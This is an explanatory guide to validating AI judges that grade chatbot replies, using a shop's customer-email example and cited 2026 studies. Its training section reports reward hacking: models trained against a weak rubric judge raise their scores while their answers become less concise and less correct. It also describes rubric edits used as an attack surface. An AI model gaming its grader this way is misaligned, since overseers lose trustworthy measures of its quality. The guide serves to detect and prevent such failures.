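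Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, this version would detect the judge that passes everything. Replacing one expert's grades with the judge's would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47, and no drop is allowed when the experts agree perfectly.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best prompt for each case, they passed in 95 (47%). Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passed on someone else's data still has to be tested on the shop's replies.

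## What agreement leaves unproved

The shop's judge agrees with the panel on 85% of replies, with a kappa of 0.48. This agreement alone doesn't show that the judge can recognise padding, that it will do as well on next month's emails, that the shop can safely use its grades to improve the model, or that better grades will help customers. Each of these claims needs a different test.

### A rule that only counts words

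Suppose we replace the judge with a rule that flags every reply above a certain length, and apply it to the same 200 replies, 40 of which the panel called too long. The rule flags 24 of those 40 and wrongly flags 14 of the other 160.

| | Judge | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Padded replies flagged (of 40) | 20 | 24 |
| Fine replies flagged (of 160) | 10 | 14 |
| Agreement with the panel | 85% | 85% |
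| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The rule agrees with the panel on 24 + 146 = 170 replies, the same number as the judge, and its kappa is slightly higher. It can do this from length alone because padded replies tend to be long. The judge may also be relying largely on length, although it costs more to run.

A set of replies matched for length can separate the two. For each padded reply, the developer finds a fine one with the same number of words. "Great question! We're happy to help. Yes, you can, within 30 days." would pair with "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box." Both have 12 words, but only the first contains filler. A long, padded reply about headphones might pair with instructions for returning a parcel from abroad, in which the customer needs every step. With 40 such pairs, the results might be:

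| | Padded replies flagged (of 40) | Fine replies flagged (of 40) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Judge that responds only to length | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Judge that recognises padding | 20 | 2 | 0.45 |

The length rule must flag as many replies in one column as in the other, because the lengths are the same. A judge could still do well by spotting stock phrases such as "Great question", so some of the padded replies should have subtler faults.

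Simple rules do surprisingly well on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trained a predictor that used only surface features of two answers, such as their length, punctuation and short strings of characters. It picked the answer people had preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench's pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. RewardBench was designed to prevent this by limiting the length of the preferred answers, but the limit overcorrected, and always picking the shorter answer was right in 59.7% of pairs. The figure for RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of both answers, was closer to chance, at 54.7%. The shop should therefore try the length rule on its own matched set. If "flag the longer ones" or "flag the shorter ones" does much better than chance, the matching has failed.

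Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the best simple rule's agreement beside the judge's, together with people's agreement with one another. The gap between people's agreement and the rule's shows how much a judge as good as a person could improve on the rule. If two groups of customers agree with a kappa of 0.75 and the length rule reaches 0.52, the gap is 0.23. If the customers reach only 0.55, the gap is 0.03, and even a judge that good would hardly do better than the rule on these replies. The developer should choose the rule's word limit on an earlier batch, because picking the limit that works best on these 200 replies would overstate the rule's agreement.

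### New rubrics and new settings

Developers often polish a rubric after validating it, then check that agreement on the old test set hasn't fallen. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that this check can miss serious damage. They used pairs of answers from which people had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful one. One collection of pairs served as the benchmark for checking edits to the rubric, and another stood for the setting where the judge would work. The table gives the worst results for each quality, with Qwen3-14B as the judge:

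| | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, original rubric | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Harmlessness, edited rubric | 70.6% | 54.7% |
| Helpfulness, original rubric | 72.8% | 61.9% |
| Helpfulness, edited rubric | 73.2% | 52.4% |

The edited harmlessness rubric did slightly better on the benchmark but lost 27.9 percentage points in the new setting. The conference abstract, *When Rubrics Backfire*, also reports this figure. Reading the rubric wouldn't have helped much to reveal the loss, because people who compared the old and new wording tended to prefer the new.

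The researchers were looking for harmful edits, so these results are close to a worst case. They also refined the rubrics using only the benchmark, as an ordinary developer would. Accuracy on the benchmark rose in all four tests, but accuracy in the new setting fell in three of them, by 0.9 to 4.7 points, and rose by 2.4 points in the other. The second set of results is a better guide to what the shop should expect from a good-faith revision, but it is still a reason for caution.

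Common safeguards were unreliable. A majority vote among three judges reduced the 27.9-point loss only to 25.7, probably because all three followed the same rubric. Requiring the edited rubric to pass a second benchmark didn't reduce that loss at all, although it more than halved the largest loss on helpfulness. The dependable test is to have people label outputs from the setting where the rubric will be used. If the shop validated its rubric on emails about returns and now wants to grade replies to complaints, the panel has to grade some of those replies.

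A judge can also do badly in a new setting even if its rubric stays the same. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges with a method called TRACE. They collected about 500 choices that programmers had made in each of three situations: automatic completion, chat, and requested edits to existing code. Each time, the programmer had picked one of two outputs, and the judge had to predict which.

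| Setting | Best judge | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68% | 83% |
| Code edits | 56% | 67% |
| Chat | 67% | 70% |

The best judges were only 6 to 18 points better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The figures for people are rough because they come from only 30 examples per setting. The judges' figures are inflated because they leave out every pair on which a judge changed its verdict when the outputs swapped places. The best judge in chat gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 36% of pairs.

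Some of these judges had scored very well on RewardBench, but those scores were a poor guide to their performance here. The programmers may also have used information that the judges lacked, such as their team's conventions. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while programmers favoured shorter ones. A company that used such a judge to improve its programming assistant could end up with longer explanations that programmers like less. The newest general-purpose model in the test was GPT-5, so current judges may do better, but a developer would have to test that with the product's own users. Earlier results showed that a judge's rank can change from one benchmark to another, and that its agreement can disappear with a different panel.

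### Using grades to choose a reply

The shop could have its model write four replies to every email and send the one the judge grades highest. The judge would then have to tell apart four replies to the same email, and its overall agreement with the panel is weak evidence that it can. Suppose simple questions usually get concise replies and complicated ones get padded replies. A judge that graded only by how complicated the question was would agree with the panel fairly often, but it would give all four replies the same grade.

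Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem with GPT-5 as the judge and four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The main measure was how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, where recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of pairs, which left the choice between them to chance.

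In a test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly increased recovery from 21% to 61%, though some easy pairs raised both figures. Landesberg used the dataset's reference scores without checking them, so errors in those scores could have affected the results.

The shop could test its own judge by having the panel rate four replies to each of 50 emails, then calculating the recovery. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement may be good enough for comparing models across many prompts.

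### Training against a judge

Suppose 20 of the 40 padded replies in the shop's batch open with filler such as "Great question!", which the judge always flags. The other 20 repeat the customer's question, which it never flags. The developer tries various instructions and keeps the set that gets the fewest flags. With those instructions, the model drops the filler openings but repeats the customer's question in all 40 replies.

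The judge now flags only its ten false alarms and misses all 40 padded replies. Its sensitivity has dropped from 50% to 0, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. The flag rate falls from 15% to 5%, which would look to the developer like a two-thirds improvement, but customers would still get as many padded replies as before.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple formula:

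judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Choosing the outputs with the highest scores favours good ones, but also those that the judge overrates or that scored well by chance. Because the judge's bias, unlike chance, carries over to the next output, a model that learns from the scores can get better at scoring higher than its outputs deserve, which researchers call reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds the same problem even without training, when developers select among outputs or revise a prompt.

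In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on medical and science questions. This method rewards a model for some answers, which makes similar answers more likely. A judge set the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Of the two judges they used, one was weak and agreed with a reference panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria, while the other agreed on 92%.

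With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the reference panel's score levelled off. On the medical questions, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A better judge helped, since the share stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

It didn't solve the problem, though. After training with the strong judge, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they used the criteria. When they judged the answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

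| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The answers probably became less concise because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each version only once. The reference panel was also made up of models, so no person confirmed that the answers had become less concise. Still, all three models agreed on the direction of the changes, and the drop in conciseness was large.

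Rewarding short answers can cause the opposite problem. Ding and colleagues describe a rubric that had come to favour brevity, which led a judge to choose minimal answers. A model trained on those choices gave one-word replies even when a short explanation would have been more useful. Anthropic warns that testing only one side of a behaviour will push a model too far towards that side. For web search, it tested both questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory. For the shop, this means checking completeness whenever it rewards conciseness.

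A developer can watch for reward hacking by also grading the answers with a second judge that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade the answers every 20 training steps, and tracked the gap between the two judges' scores. A constant gap may mean only that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap is a warning sign of reward hacking. The second judge may share some of the first one's faults, so people should also grade new outputs from time to time. In the shop's case, a panel that labelled 50 replies from the new instructions would find about ten that repeated the customer's question, all of which the judge would have passed.

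### Whether readers are better off

Even a perfect judge measures only what its criterion describes. The shop's rules usually count refund details as unneeded. Suppose the model learns to leave them out, and the judge and the panel agree that the replies are more concise. If many customers then write back to ask when they will get their money, the rule was a mistake.

An A/B test could show this. The shop would randomly assign half its customers to the old instructions and half to the new, then count how many in each group write again within a week and how many send back headphones without the original box. The second count matters because fewer emails could mean either that customers understood the reply or that they gave up.

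Such tests need many customers. If 10% currently write again, the shop would need about 3,200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%, using the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic adds that A/B tests cover only changes a company releases, and often don't explain why a figure changed. A small user study can help explain the change. The shop could show ten people a reply, ask what they would do next, and see who forgets the box.

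Asking people only whether they liked a reply is less informative. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), users rated a model's responses as more thoughtful after a wait of 9 to 20 seconds than after 2 seconds. A shorter reply might therefore get a worse rating just because it arrives sooner. People can also be confident and wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a model gave answers without explanations or sources, participants who saw a wrong answer were more confident than those who saw a right one. Yet only 22% of them answered the question correctly, compared with 67% of those who saw a right answer. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and don't expect the difference in confidence to hold generally, but the result is a good reason to check what readers do as well as what they report.

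In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe judges that check short messages explaining why Netflix recommends a title. The researchers call agreement with people necessary but not sufficient, so besides testing the judges, Netflix ran a five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members. Members who saw the explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play.

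Both increases were statistically significant, and Netflix considers them meaningful at its scale. But the comparison group saw no explanations, so the test supports showing explanations that the judges approved over showing none. It doesn't show whether those explanations were better for members than ones the judges would have rejected. To find that out, Netflix would have to compare explanations with higher and lower grades. The shop's test of two sets of instructions would be closer to that comparison.

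There is little evidence that a judge can predict what users will do, though predicting it would be much cheaper than measuring it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges tried to predict whether users of a research assistant had been satisfied with its personalised output. None did better than always giving the more common answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) warns that in published collections of A/B tests on web pages, the new version usually wins. A judge that always picked the new version would be right about 75% to 85% of the time but would be no help in choosing between versions. The paper's own method gave an inconclusive result on unseen tests.

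### The case for relying on a validated judge

These objections could apply to people too. Researchers who rated the same idea twice often disagreed with themselves, and in Mittal's study, the majority of a group matched the user's choice only 67% to 83% of the time. A model judge can apply the same rubric to every reply the shop sends, while an employee might have time to read 20 a week. If the realistic alternative is one hurried employee, a judge with known error rates may well be the better way to monitor quality.

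That argument is much weaker when the judge's errors are systematic than when they are random. Three customers may each miss different kinds of padding, but a judge that misses repeated questions will keep missing them across a thousand replies.

A judge can still be useful for comparisons if its error rates stay constant. The shop's judge catches 50% of padded replies and wrongly flags 6.25% of fine ones. If new instructions reduce the true share of padded replies from 20% to 10%, the judge's flag rate will fall from 15% to 10.6%. False alarms add about the same amount to both rates, so they mostly cancel out. The measured drop is less than half the true one, mainly because the judge misses half the padded replies, but the better instructions still get the lower flag rate.

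*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, is an encouraging example. The researchers graded every model configuration with two judges. The second judge's scores were 4 to 15 points higher, but every statistically significant comparison of interest stayed significant and in the same direction. Because the increase varied by as much as 11 points, though, switching judges could have reversed a small difference between two configurations.

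A judge's errors don't cancel out in a comparison if the change being tested affects them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was supposed to count false claims by AI agents working in a team, but also counted cases where an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. These reports were linked to the change the researchers were studying, so the error biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them the same way, so a better model wouldn't have fixed it.

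The same can happen when new instructions change the length of the replies, so the shop still needs the panel to grade some replies from each set.

Anthropic's guide goes further and argues that occasional human review is enough once the grading system is robust. Netflix's experience partly supports this. Its judges stayed within the limits set by human raters in every weekly check of the five-week test, so the company didn't need to retune them. But the reviewers kept finding problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures, such as explanations that met every required criterion and still read oddly. Kong and colleagues caution that their experiments lasted months, too short a time to know how changes over several years would affect the judges.

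Occasional review of the judge's grades is reasonable while the product, rubric and judge stay the same and nobody uses the grades for training. But Anthropic recommends frequent comparison with experts for subjective work such as research reports. It tested a length limit for Claude Code internally for several weeks without finding a problem, then found one with a broader set of evaluations.

### Rechecking after a change

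Netflix's routine is a useful model for a large service. Each week during the test, people graded about 300 explanations. The sample included ones that the judge had passed at once, passed after a revision and rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people graded each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The judge had to meet this condition on every measure, such as sensitivity:

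judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters catch 90%, 84% and 78% of the faulty explanations. Their average is 84% and the standard deviation is 6 points, so the judge has to catch at least 72%, which is two standard deviations below the average. The limit is lower in weeks when people also find the material difficult, which seems fair. But if the raters catch 90%, 70% and 50%, the limit falls to 30%, and a very poor judge would pass. A developer who copies this rule should add a fixed minimum.

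The shop is much smaller and can concentrate on the times when something changes:

| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | The panel grades about 200 new replies, chosen at random. The developer compares the judge's sensitivity and specificity with the old figures. |
| The rubric | The judge regrades the saved replies, and a person reads every reply whose verdict changed. The panel then labels a fresh batch with the new wording. |
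| The judge or its prompt | The old and new judges grade the same replies, and the panel labels some of them. The developer repeats the tests for length and order. |
| The kind of email | The panel grades a batch of the new kind, and the developer reports the results separately. |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | The panel grades about 50 replies a month, including some the judge passed. |

An automatically updated model counts as a new judge even if the provider keeps the same name. *LLM Judges as Raters* treats a version change as a separate source of error. The developer shouldn't put scores from two judges on the same chart, because a shift like the one in *Damage Predicts Recovery* would look like a real improvement.

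That study also compared two judges without having a person label all 3,000 responses they graded. The judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled those and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed the errors the judges shared. Because disagreements made up half of the labelled sample but only 8% of all responses, the researchers counted each labelled agreement as about 11 responses and each disagreement as one. After this weighting, the first judge matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses and the second on 90.0%, so the researchers kept the first.

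Before any recheck, the developer should write down the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever the new version achieves. Netflix requires a person to approve a new rubric before it goes live, and keeps the old one in case the new one causes trouble. The shop should do the same, but if its model has changed too, it also needs to test the old judge on the new replies.
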